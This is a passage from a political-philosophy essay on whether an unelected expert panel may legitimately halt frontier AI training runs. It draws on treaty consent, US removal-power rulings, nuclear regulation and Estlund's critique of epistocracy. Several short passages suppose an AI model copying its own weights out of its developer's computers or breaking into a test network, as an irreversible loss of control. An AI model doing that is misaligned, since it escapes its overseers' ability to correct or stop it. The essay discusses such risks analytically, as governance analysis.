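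- It gives outsiders the information they need to check all this and to contest its aims.

The more of the conditions about injustice, benefits and integrity an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution that fails one or two can still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it is able and willing to improve.

A halt panel would find the last condition hard to meet. It would have good reasons for secrecy, since full results from a biological weapons test might help someone build the weapon. But Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet. Buyers assume the worst of such a seller, and outsiders could not tell an honest panel from a corrupt one if both kept their evidence secret. Letting independent, vetted specialists read the full evidence and publish their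 verdict would ease the problem, provided the panel did not choose them.

State consent may still matter for other reasons. In *Law Beyond the State*, Besson accepts that consent is not what makes international law legitimate but argues that it may have a different role, which its critics overlook. Consent has at least a practical role here, because states control the police, the courts and the power supply, and a panel cannot enforce a halt without their agreement.

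### Whose consent counts

A treaty could require political authorities to ratify an expert finding by vote before it binds anyone. Such a vote gives the state's approval, which even in a democracy is only weakly linked to the people's approval. Citizens elect a government on taxes, health care and immigration, and may never have heard a candidate mention AI training. That government negotiates the treaty and the legislature approves it. When the expert panel later orders a halt, a minister or diplomat will usually decide whether to object.

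Bodansky gives an example from environmental law. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, member states can vote to ban commercial trade in a species, and the ban binds every member that does not opt out. This lets the rules keep up with the science, as the rules of a halt treaty would also need to. But the executive ordinarily decides whether to opt out, so a new rule can take effect without the legislature's approval. In the United States, the law on federal agency procedure exempts foreign affairs, so a halt adopted through a treaty might not go through the public comment normally required for a domestic regulation.

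Some theorists would instead apply the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. For AI, that includes nearly everybody. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026), an article by the security studies researcher Muhammad Amir published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, gives an example. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, Amir writes, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Users in other countries lost access because of a ruling by a government they could not vote for.

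A company that stops its own training run binds nobody else, so it needs no political authority to do so. But if it continues a run that might cause a catastrophe, it exposes people everywhere to a risk they had no chance to refuse. The all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, therefore counts at least as strongly against letting companies decide for themselves as it does against an unelected panel.

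It is harder to decide how much say each person should have. If a dangerous model could kill anyone, everyone has a similar stake in avoiding that. The losses from a halt are much less even, since they fall on investors, engineers, countries with large AI industries and people who would have benefited first. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, holds that equal votes are fair only when stakes are roughly equal. Lefkowitz (2016) points out in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that, on this view, laws made by equal votes despite unequal stakes would be illegitimate. An association of democratic states avoids this difficulty because each state can decide whether to join, but a halt treaty would have little effect if the leading AI power declined to join.

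The United States and China could therefore prevent almost any halt from working, and in MIRI's draft they would hold the only vetoes on its Executive Council. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause on frontier AI, argues that even a treaty between the two would represent the Earth's people better than the present race does. She has a point, since the alternative is a handful of company boards. But the two countries contain only about a fifth of the world's population, and most of those people live in China, where voters cannot remove the national government.

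Other countries' consent to such a treaty would also be suspect. If countries had to join in order to buy advanced chips, a small democracy would be much like a poor country that has no practical choice but to join the World Trade Organization. The panel might then treat the treaty's sponsors leniently. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A panel that halted runs in Brazil or India but accepted excuses from American and Chinese companies would fail the test of integrity, however good its science was.

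Whether Washington and Beijing would see a halt as legitimate is a separate problem. Amir doubts that Washington would accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was complying, or that Beijing would stop while American firms were ahead. Buchanan and Keohane believe that support based on moral reasons can keep an institution going when members' interests change, which is when a halt would need it. That is plausible for trade rules, where a country loses some exports when another cheats. But a government that thinks its survival depends on winning is unlikely to wait for a trusted panel to confirm that its rival has stopped too.

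### Three test cases

Suppose a group of eminent scientists, whom nobody has appointed, concludes that a model in training can design a new pathogen, and persuades the company renting out the computers to cut off the run. Later evaluations prove them right. By Raz's test, the developer might have done better to obey them. But the scientists hold no office, answer to no one and could be wrong next time, and another equally confident group could stop another run on worse evidence. Even if they were right to intervene this time, that does not give them authority over AI training.

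Suppose an elected legislature sets up a panel, which follows its procedures and halts a training run for six months, but the key test turns out to have been faulty. The developer still had a duty to stop, because it could not reserve the right to obey only correct rulings, but it deserves a public explanation and perhaps compensation. If the panel had ignored its own rules, the objection would be to its integrity as well as its mistake. If it kept making such mistakes, it would eventually fail Raz's test. A mistaken clearance is different because it does not order anyone to train, so a developer with doubts can still stop without defying the panel.

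The hardest case is a halt that only governments without free elections have ratified. If state consent is enough, the halt is legitimate for those states, as it would be for democracies. Buchanan and Keohane would presume it illegitimate, because those governments had no democratic authority to pass on. The halt might still deserve support if the danger were grave, no better institution were available and the treaty let democracies join on fair terms. Even then, a developer in a country that never signed would have no treaty obligation to stop. An engineer in a signatory country may never have had a vote on the halt, but she would still have a good reason not to restart the run in secret, since other people would bear the risk.

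## The case for letting experts rule

Even a government with every right to make halt rulings itself might do better to hand them to a panel of scientists. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. Training a model past the halt trigger may do damage that nobody can undo.
2. When a model meets the trigger, the officials in charge will gain more from continuing than the public will.
3. Experts judge the evidence better than officials do.
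4. The law can shield a panel of experts from the pressure that officials face.
5. Governments should therefore delegate the halt ruling to a panel before the moment comes.

The case for making the panel's ruling binding depends on officials being tempted to continue training and the panel not being tempted. Irreversible damage and expert skill don't justify a binding ruling on their own, because a government could take the panel's advice and still make the decision itself.

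### Whether a halt could come too late

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of an AI system more capable than its developers would be irreversible, and that it could happen before training ends. A model might copy its own weights out of the company's computers, or a thief might steal them, and nobody could recall the copies. With most policies, a government can correct its mistakes after seeing the results, and voters can punish it if it is slow, but neither remedy helps if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe.

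Mistaken halts can also do lasting damage, since some patients may die waiting for a drug and a country that stops alone may never regain its lead. Defenders of delegation can reply that a developer can save the model's weights and resume training later, so a mistaken halt usually only delays the work. That reply is strong when a halt lasts a few weeks and binds every leading developer, but weak when it is long and rivals ignore it. It is also only a reason to have someone cautious decide quickly, and that person could be a minister.

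### Why officials might keep training

A careful minister might still break a promise to halt AI training. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even sensible governments break good promises. A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce in advance but not the best one to carry out when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it declares that it will never pay for dams to protect them. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them is the sensible choice, and people build there because they foresee this.

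A halt trigger could fail in the same way. A government announces that it will stop any run that meets the trigger, hoping to deter such runs. A company starts one anyway, and by the time tests show danger, it has spent most of the money and is weeks from finishing. Even an honest government may decide that the finished model is worth more than a halt, and companies that expect this will ignore the announcement.

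Majone's trustee is meant to solve this problem by making the promise hard to break. Such a promise, which economists call a credible commitment, would also matter to rival governments, because Beijing has more reason to stop training if Washington can't quietly restart, and vice versa.

Officials' own incentives add to the problem. Suppose continuing a training run would bring society 10 units of benefit now and 15 units of expected harm later. The incumbent gets credit for the whole benefit but counts only 40% of the harm, because much of it would fall on foreigners or arrive after the next election. The table compares this case with one where the expected harm is only 8 units.

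| | Expected harm of 15 | Expected harm of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of continuing | 10 | 10 |
| Harm the incumbent counts | 6 | 3.2 |
| Value of continuing to the incumbent | 4 | 6.8 |
| Value of continuing to society | −5 | 2 |
| Incumbent's choice | Continues, wrongly | Continues, rightly |
| Choice of a panel that believes the harm is 15 | Halts, rightly | Halts, wrongly |

This incumbent would stop only if the harm exceeded 25, although society is better off stopping whenever it exceeds 10. A panel that counts the harm in full would stop at 10, but it could halt training by mistake. If the panel believes the harm is 15, halting saves society 5 if the panel is right and loses society 2 if the harm is really 8. On these numbers, society should want the panel as long as the chance that the harm is 15 rather than 8 is above two in seven, or about 29%.

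An incumbent who could override a halt without public embarrassment would do so in both cases, and the panel would achieve nothing. But suppose that overriding a halt causes the incumbent embarrassment equivalent to 5 units. The incumbent would then let the halt stand when the harm is 15 and override it when the harm is 8, so society gets the right result both times. Nobody will know the real numbers this precisely, but an override that an official must defend in public is very different from one that a minister can sign unnoticed.

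The obvious objection is that officials don't always want to continue training. After a frightening incident, voters may reward a politician for stopping everything, and the incumbent might then count 150% of the harm instead of 40%. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, as Amir described. But that order took a product off the market, so it is weak evidence of whether a government would give up its lead by stopping a training run. A panel tied to a written trigger could also refuse to halt training during a panic. The commitment argument therefore still holds if officials sometimes overreact, but it would fail if they usually got the balance right.

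### Whether experts would judge better

Officials have to rely on somebody to interpret a test result, and specialists are more likely to notice that a model failed because the testers gave it poor tools. Choosing the specialists is the harder problem. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people agree much less about what counts as expertise in AI risk than about expertise in nuclear safety. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and their familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted how they perceived the risk. Researchers at the leading companies also expect AGI much sooner than academics do. Whoever picks the panel's members can therefore influence its rulings.

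Defenders can reply that the panel only has to judge better than the officials it replaces, and that officials choose their own advisers too. This is a fair reply, and it is most convincing when the panel's question is narrow, such as whether a model has met a trigger that governments wrote beforehand. It is less convincing when the panel has to estimate how large the harm would be, because it could easily estimate 15 when the true figure is 8. A panel helps only if it revises its estimates when the evidence changes, and members whom nobody can dismiss have less to lose by refusing to.

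### Whether the law can shield a panel

Lawmakers usually protect an agency by giving its leaders long, fixed terms and barring their dismissal except for misconduct. In 2026 the US Supreme Court removed most of that protection from agencies that exercise power over private parties. The case began in 2025, when President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

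The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the President by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to remove the subordinates who exercise it. An agency exercises that power when it enforces a law against private parties. Roberts also defended the result on democratic grounds, arguing that voters know whom to blame and fire when the President can remove these officials. He added that freeing an agency from the President does not bring about "a promised land of technocratic governance", because Congress often gains influence over it instead. Justice Sotomayor dissented, objecting that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice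 and that the Constitution has no provision specifically on removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to preserve the independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The justices refused to let the President remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, while her case continued, because he had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer his allegation of mortgage fraud. They based the exception on a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the country's founding. In a footnote, they added that they were not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy, so it is an unpromising place for a panel that could halt AI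 training.

An American panel that could stop a company's training run would be enforcing a law against a private party, so the President could probably dismiss its members at will. The Court left more room for bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress can therefore probably protect a panel's members from dismissal only if the panel is limited to advising. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed her board before the decision. Her board would control a government project rather than private companies, but it is hard to see why that would give the President less power over the board.

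Presidential control had already reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The President fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. Hanson was the first commissioner any president had fired since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman defended the decision in NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, saying that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

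The President can also influence an agency's rules without removing its members. Under a February 2025 order, the White House reviews the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's significant draft rules before the public sees them, and the President decides any disagreement, as E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* explains. A note in the National Law Review adds that, since the ruling in Slaughter's case, the President can enforce this review by firing an agency head who refuses it. If a halt panel's test standards had to pass through such a review, the panel could lose control over what triggers a halt even if all its members kept their seats.

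Adam Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. The law professor Jud Mathews disagrees, arguing in The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) that a nuclear accident is now more likely unless other institutions compensate. His claim is a prediction based on incentives, and too little time has passed for accident records to test it.

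The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, the minimum number of members an agency needs to act, or a supermajority vote. How these rules would affect a halt depends on the default. In a safety-case system, training needs the panel's approval, so a President who empties the panel also stops the training, but with a halt trigger, training continues until the panel finds danger, so emptying the panel prevents any halt. A quorum requirement therefore works much better with a safety-case system than with a halt trigger.

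Other countries can still legally protect panel members from dismissal. The ruling also did not address treaty bodies, but an American agency would have to enforce a treaty body's order to an American company, and the President would control that agency. Laws against dismissal also don't protect a panel from the AI industry, which can offer panel members their next jobs.

### When delegation is justified

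Economists and political theorists have tried to work out which decisions a democracy should give to officials voters can't remove. Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), compare politicians who want to be re-elected with officials who want their profession to think them competent. They favour the officials for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort. For tasks that redistribute money, the choice depends on how well the legislature can instruct the officials.

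In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argue that elected officials may pander, choosing what looks right to voters over what they know to be right, especially when voters know little about the question and learn the results slowly. Those conditions favour unelected decision-makers, whom Maskin and Tirole call judges, but they would give judges narrower discretion than politicians.

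Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). A legislature should insulate an agency only if it can state the goal clearly, if public preferences are reasonably settled, and if politicians would have trouble keeping their promises. The agency should not make big choices about values or who wins and loses. A halt clearly meets the condition about promises but meets the others less well.

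| Question | Central bank | Nuclear regulator | Halt panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal measurable? | Yes, as an inflation rate | Partly, as an estimated accident rate | For some capabilities, but not for acceptable risk |
| Are public preferences settled? | Mostly, since few people want high inflation | On avoiding accidents, but less so on nuclear power itself | On avoiding catastrophe, but not on what to give up for it |
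| Are the distributional effects small? | No, but they are spread widely | Fairly small and often local | Only if the halt is short |
| Can outsiders check performance? | Yes, within a few years | Partly, from faults and near misses | Only some mistakes, perhaps too late |

Theorists disagree about what follows when a decision's effects take years to appear. Maskin and Tirole see this delay as a reason to keep the decision away from elections, because voters would reward a reckless official long before the harm appeared. But the same delay makes a panel's mistakes hard to correct. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work well because their peers can see how they perform, and the peers of a panel that could halt AI training often couldn't see this.

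These tests support giving an expert panel a narrow power. The panel could decide whether a model has met a specific, written capability trigger and, if it has, halt training for some weeks. A halt of several years would shift wealth and power between countries and decide how much risk the public should accept for the benefits of AI. Under Tucker's conditions, elected officials should make that choice. However, a government determined to continue could wait for the panel's halt to expire.

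### Central banks and nuclear regulators

Central banks are the usual model for credible commitment, and an American example predates the Constitution. During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Its members realised they would have to tie their own hands, as Roberts put it in the Federal Reserve case, and in 1781 they moved the power to create money to a bank. Alexander Hamilton later wanted a national bank whose directors could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies." A government with a dangerous but nearly finished AI model would face a similar temptation.

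But central banks have a much easier job. They adjust interest rates in small steps and can correct mistakes once they see the results, whereas a panel that could halt AI training might only ever make two or three enormous rulings. A central bank can also control inflation at home whatever other countries do, while a country that halts training alone is still exposed to the models its rivals build.

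A nuclear regulator is a closer comparison, since its job is to prevent rare disasters. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Mathews explains that Congress separated these roles because mixing safety decisions with politics and industry pressure had gone badly. It left promotion with the part of government that answers to the President and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The US government's technical centre for AI raises a similar concern, because it sits inside the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American business. A panel with the power to halt AI training would need to be outside any department responsible for promoting the industry.

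The comparison with nuclear power is weak because AI is less well understood. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a reactor designer must show an expected rate of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Engineers understand reactors well enough to attempt that calculation, but nobody can yet do it for AI systems much more advanced than today's. Unlike a reactor, a model can also be stolen and run elsewhere.

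According to Mathews, the nuclear regulator's caution led many companies to rely on it, and they lost the habit and the training to analyse their own risks. AI developers might do the same if a panel made the safety decisions for them. Mathews hopes insurance will remain a check, since the law requires reactor operators to carry private cover and insurers can raise premiums for careless ones. Governments could require AI developers to insure their training runs, although no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

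### Holding the panel to account

A panel can be accountable even if nobody can give it orders. Courts and legislatures already hold expert agencies to account without having the same expertise. Caputo (2025) describes how they do this in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, which draws lessons from American agencies about handing decisions to AI systems.

The first safeguard is for a halt panel to publish its reasons, which it could do within days of halting or clearing a training run. In American law, a court conducting hard-look review checks whether an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, rather than better ones invented afterwards. The panel's staff also need a way to disagree. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, consider a technical objection, and a surrogate can present the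 case so that the employee stays anonymous.

Fixed terms keep members from fearing the next election, and a single long term that can't be renewed keeps them from seeking favour with whoever reappoints them. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so no President can easily replace them all at once. Governments still need a way to remove a corrupt member, and the rules in Cook's case are a good model. Under those rules, the government must explain its evidence, give the member a chance to respond, and bring a charge serious enough to show unfitness for the job, so it can't remove someone just to appoint a friendlier replacement.

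Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover more than bribery, because a panellist who owns shares in a company, or hopes to work for it, has a reason to let its training runs continue and halt its rivals'. The rules could ban such shareholdings and bar members from taking industry jobs for several years after they leave. The law that set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models, also limits each party to three of the five seats, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people from whom the President can choose. A similar list would make it harder to fill a halt panel with people who had already promised to decide a certain way.

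Judicial review lets a halted developer argue that the panel broke its own rules. Judges are generalists and usually get involved after the decision, as Mathews points out, so they are better at checking the panel's procedure than its reading of a biology test. If a judge suspends a halt while the case proceeds, training continues through the period the panel thought dangerous. A treaty could keep the halt in force during a fast appeal and compensate the developer if the panel loses.

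Expiry dates are useful, but they suit the panel's mandate better than individual halts. If each halt lapses unless politicians renew it, an incumbent who wants training to continue only has to do nothing to undo the commitment to let experts decide. It is safer for the panel itself to reconsider each halt every few weeks and publish its reasons for extending it. The panel's mandate can expire after perhaps five years, so that legislators have to vote on whether they still want such a body, preferably when no training run depends on the result.

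## The case that expertise gives no right to decide

The case for a binding panel rests partly on the claim that experts judge the evidence better than officials do. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that they have a right to rule. An expert may be correct, but other people can still ask who made the expert their boss. On his account, a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, let alone to a panel that could halt AI training.

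### Being right and being in charge

Estlund uses the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best. He thinks the argument for it makes three claims:

- Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
- A few people know better than the rest which decisions those are.
- Their knowledge entitles them to rule.

Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this entitles those people to decide. He argues that the state may force people to obey only if it has a justification acceptable from every qualified point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a racist's objection to equal rights has no weight. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, the state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing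 atheists. Estlund adds that whenever somebody names a group as the wisest, some reasonable person will doubt it.

A harder test for Estlund's acceptability requirement is a halt that prevents a catastrophe. Suppose a panel of scientists stops a training run, and the finished model would have shut down hospitals and water supplies in dozens of countries. Only the panel understood the evidence at the time. Estlund already grants that experts can be right, so the panel's being right does not refute him. But an engineer could sensibly have doubted the panel, perhaps because its last alarm was false. If her doubt is enough to make a forced halt wrong, meeting the requirement means letting a great many people die.

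The comparison with religion also looks weak here, because an engineer who is wrong about the model puts other people in danger and an atheist who is wrong about God does not. Estlund treats the absence of authority as the default, so nobody has a power that can't be justified. For AI training, this default means that the run continues. But the state also uses force to protect the run, since the police would arrest anyone who cut the data centre's power. If a halt needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, protecting the run seems to need one too.

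Estlund's own treatment of emergencies gives the panel more support. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says after a plane crash, and he refuses. Estlund argues that Joe still has a duty to obey, because his refusal was wrong and a wrongful refusal does not free him. The duty holds even if she makes a modest mistake, such as sending Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks fresh water should come first. Her authority depends partly on her training, so expertise does help justify authority in an emergency.

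But the example only partly supports a panel's authority. Estlund separates the power to create a duty to obey from the permission to enforce it, and the example establishes only the duty. Engineers might therefore be wrong to ignore a competent panel even if the panel had no right to send in the police. Engineers who disagree about a test result also have much more room for honest doubt than Joe, who can see the wreck. A flight attendant is in charge for an hour or two, while a halt could last for years.

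Estlund's argument also applies only to people who claim power because they are wise. A panel created by an elected legislature need not claim that, since its members can say the legislature gave them their power. He compares democratic lawmaking to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. He objects to giving educated people extra votes because it would formally and permanently put some citizens under others. A legislature that can abolish its panel has not done that to its own citizens, but people in other countries had no part in creating the panel and can't abolish it.

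Other philosophers attack the acceptability requirement. David Copp called one of its key features a stipulation and Gerald Gaus called the argument for it "very modest", as Estlund acknowledges in his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011). Mulligan argues that objections of Estlund's kind would defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement as well as epistocracy. This is a serious problem for halts, since a reasonable person could object to letting company boards, ministers, scientists or a referendum decide. Estlund replies that majority rule needs less justification, because under equal voting no group is permanently subordinate to another. That is a reason to prefer a minister whom voters can remove over a panel that chooses its own successors, but it doesn't show that every reasonable person would accept the minister.

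In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund wants a procedure that is likely to get things right and that people can also accept. He never claimed that numbers alone give a right to rule, since a coin toss would be just as fair as a vote. Caplan's reply is still a problem for Estlund if the experts do know best and ignoring them would do enormous harm.

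### What guardians would have to know

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl criticises guardianship, which is government by an elite of superior knowledge and virtue. In an essay drawn from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, he describes the qualifications guardians would need. They would need the moral knowledge to recognise the public good, the knowledge of how to achieve it, and the virtue, meaning the ability and the will, to pursue it.

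AI scientists can plausibly claim some of the technical knowledge needed to decide on a halt, such as whether a model can attack a power grid. Dahl held that policy judgments always need moral knowledge as well, and skill at measuring models doesn't provide it. A legislature could supply the moral judgment by setting the conditions for a halt itself, but they wouldn't cover a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to include.

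Experts' virtue is harder to check than their knowledge. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, discusses Dahl's further arguments that an elite can't be relied on to do what it knows is right unless the people control it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects both, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and therefore doubts the moral case for universal suffrage. But even a very able panel could grow careless if nobody could question its rulings, so the need for checks doesn't depend on everyone being equally competent.

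Dahl's objection also applies to politicians, so it would still hold if one minister, deciding in secret, made the halt ruling instead of scientists. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes Kennette Benedict, who uses Dahl's essay to criticise leaving nuclear policy to leaders and officials. The philosopher Cristina Lafont similarly objects to asking citizens to defer blindly to anyone.

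### Two defences of unelected decision-makers

The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defended epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), agrees with Estlund that superior knowledge is not enough to justify power. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post by Caplan on Bet On It, quotes Brennan's example of a nutritionist, who may not force people to follow a diet however good it would be for them. Brennan relies instead on what he calls an anti-authority tenet, which holds that ignorant or incompetent people should not have power over others. In his view, experts gain power only because the incompetent lose it.

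This argument suits AI halts better than the one Estlund attacks. If a legislature can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, the people it puts at risk have a complaint, whether or not anyone else is wise. But disqualifying the legislature doesn't show who should replace it, and scientists can be incompetent too. A scientist who excels at testing models may be no better than a minister at predicting how a rival government will react to a halt.

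In a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan also argues that if some form of epistocracy, despite its realistic flaws, turned out to work better than democracy, people should adopt it. He thinks there are good grounds to presume some form would, but admits that this is speculation because nobody has tried the most promising forms. For AI halts, a trial might consist of one ruling. Results also depend on more than who judges best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that the available options may vary with the procedure. For example, governments might obey a halt that their elected leaders had negotiated but ignore the same halt if scientists ordered it, so a panel with better judgment could get worse results.

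The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) that nobody should be the judge in their own cause, as politicians are when a decision affects their chances of re-election. This defence doesn't depend on experts being wiser than anyone else. Many countries therefore let independent commissions draw electoral boundaries. The commissions follow strict guidelines that all parties have had to accept, and parliament keeps ultimate control but stays out of individual decisions.

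Pettit thinks criminal sentencing needs similar protection. Massachusetts had lighter sentences than many other American states and compared well on crime. But in the 1988 presidential campaign, George Bush used a terrible crime by Willy Horton, a prisoner on furlough, to make the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, look soft on crime. Politicians could overreact to a frightening AI incident in the same way. Pettit also describes the opposite pressure, from lobbying. When a policy helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot, the few have more reason to organise. A halt fits that description because its losses are unevenly spread.

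He thinks such commissions are consistent with democracy because he considers a government democratic when its decisions rest on reasons that citizens commonly accept as relevant, not when it carries out the people's will. Elections encourage politicians to look for policies supported by such reasons, but a majority or a well-connected elite can still push through policies that serve only itself. Citizens therefore need to be able to contest decisions. This gives them control, rather as newspaper editors control what authors publish even when they change nothing, because they could have stepped in.

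A halt panel could meet that standard if courts could hear challenges, the public could comment on the trigger in advance and parliament kept ultimate control. In the terms used for the treaty proposals, that would be a reversible halt rather than a final ruling. But people need to see the basis for a decision to challenge it, and a halt panel would have to keep some of its evidence secret. Pettit's commissions, like the agencies Tucker would insulate, work best when people agree on the goal. Where they don't, he suggests, shared reasons may still favour a particular procedure, which could be an impartial committee, a majority vote or a lottery.

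### Experts with something at stake

AI experts can also have a personal stake in whether training is halted. Many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that a halt would stop, partly because outsiders have little access to those models. Academics may depend on the same companies for grants, computing time or their students' jobs. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until 2023, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, spent more than a decade at Meta. Their employment does not show that their opinions are insincere, but a citizen who knew nothing else about them could reasonably want someone else to decide.

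Other experts have publicly committed themselves to stopping. The MIRI researchers who drafted its treaty want superintelligence postponed, and Yoshua Bengio signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. This differs from owning shares because someone may favour a halt on the evidence, and a rule excluding everyone with a settled opinion would exclude most people who have studied the question. Still, a developer whose training run is judged by a panel of campaigners has grounds to doubt that any test result would have cleared it.

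Financial interest can also favour a halt. In Tribe's *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026), Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington advises some scepticism about warnings from technology leaders, who may be using them for marketing or to keep out new competitors. A leading company might welcome a halt that stopped its rivals from catching up. So a warning from a company's own scientist may not be trustworthy even if it seems to go against the company's interests.

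Balancing a panel's membership would help, but Estlund explains why it might not be enough. He considers a scheme that gives educated people more votes on the grounds that education improves judgment. Critics say that the educated come disproportionately from certain races and classes, so the designers correct for race and class. Someone could still suspect that the corrected group has a higher proportion of racists than the population at large, which nobody could realistically test. Estlund doesn't claim that the suspicion is true, but given the history of privileged groups ruling others, he thinks it is reasonable enough to count as an objection.

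AI experts are open to the same suspicion, because they chose to enter the field. Those who fear the technology may go into safety research, and those who are excited by it may join AI companies. A panel with equal numbers from each group would still leave out people who never found AI interesting enough to study. This is a good reason not to let a panel decide how much risk the public should accept. This bias matters much less when the panel reports that a model broke into a test network, because a team with the opposite bias can repeat the test.

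### When the experts disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Hinton and Bengio signed the October 2026 letter calling for an international body, along with other scientists from 34 countries. LeCun did not sign it, CNA reported, and has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories also blamed poor security for some of the break-ins, so the two sides may disagree less about what went wrong than about what it implies for future models. The number of signatures doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how many scientists read the letter and declined to sign.

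LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, and one side may be right, but a minister can't follow the people who know best unless she can tell who they are. According to *Authority and Expertise*, an expert's authority makes up for the unreliability of the person who obeys, so it is justified only if obeying doesn't lead that person into much the same problem. A minister who can't interpret the test results has to decide which scientists to believe, which may take the same skill. She may end up choosing the ones whose answer suits her.

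In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter argues that political decisions often involve complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise doesn't exist, and that expertise therefore can't justify authority over those decisions. Predicting whether a new kind of AI model will cause a catastrophe looks like one of those issues, but checking whether the model can find a flaw in a piece of software does not.

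Agreement among experts could restore some of their claim to decide, depending on how they reached it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their judgments are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will have a correct majority about 84% of the time, and eleven will have one about 92% of the time. But if all five rely on the same faulty test, they are no more reliable than one of them. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time, so adding experts makes the majority less reliable.

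Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes the question has a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but it is less clear that there is one to how much risk a society should run. Even if experts agreed unanimously on both questions, only their answer about copying would clearly be more credible because many of them agreed.

The most persuasive agreement would come from scientists who expected opposite results. Before a training run starts, Bengio and LeCun could each write down what result would convince them that the model was dangerous, and then agree on one test that both would accept. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration. If the model failed that test, their agreement would count for more than hundreds of signatures from people who were already worried. A shared mistake would also be less likely if two laboratories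 reached the same result with different methods. A record of earlier predictions that came true would help outsiders decide whom to trust, though nobody can build much of a record on catastrophes.

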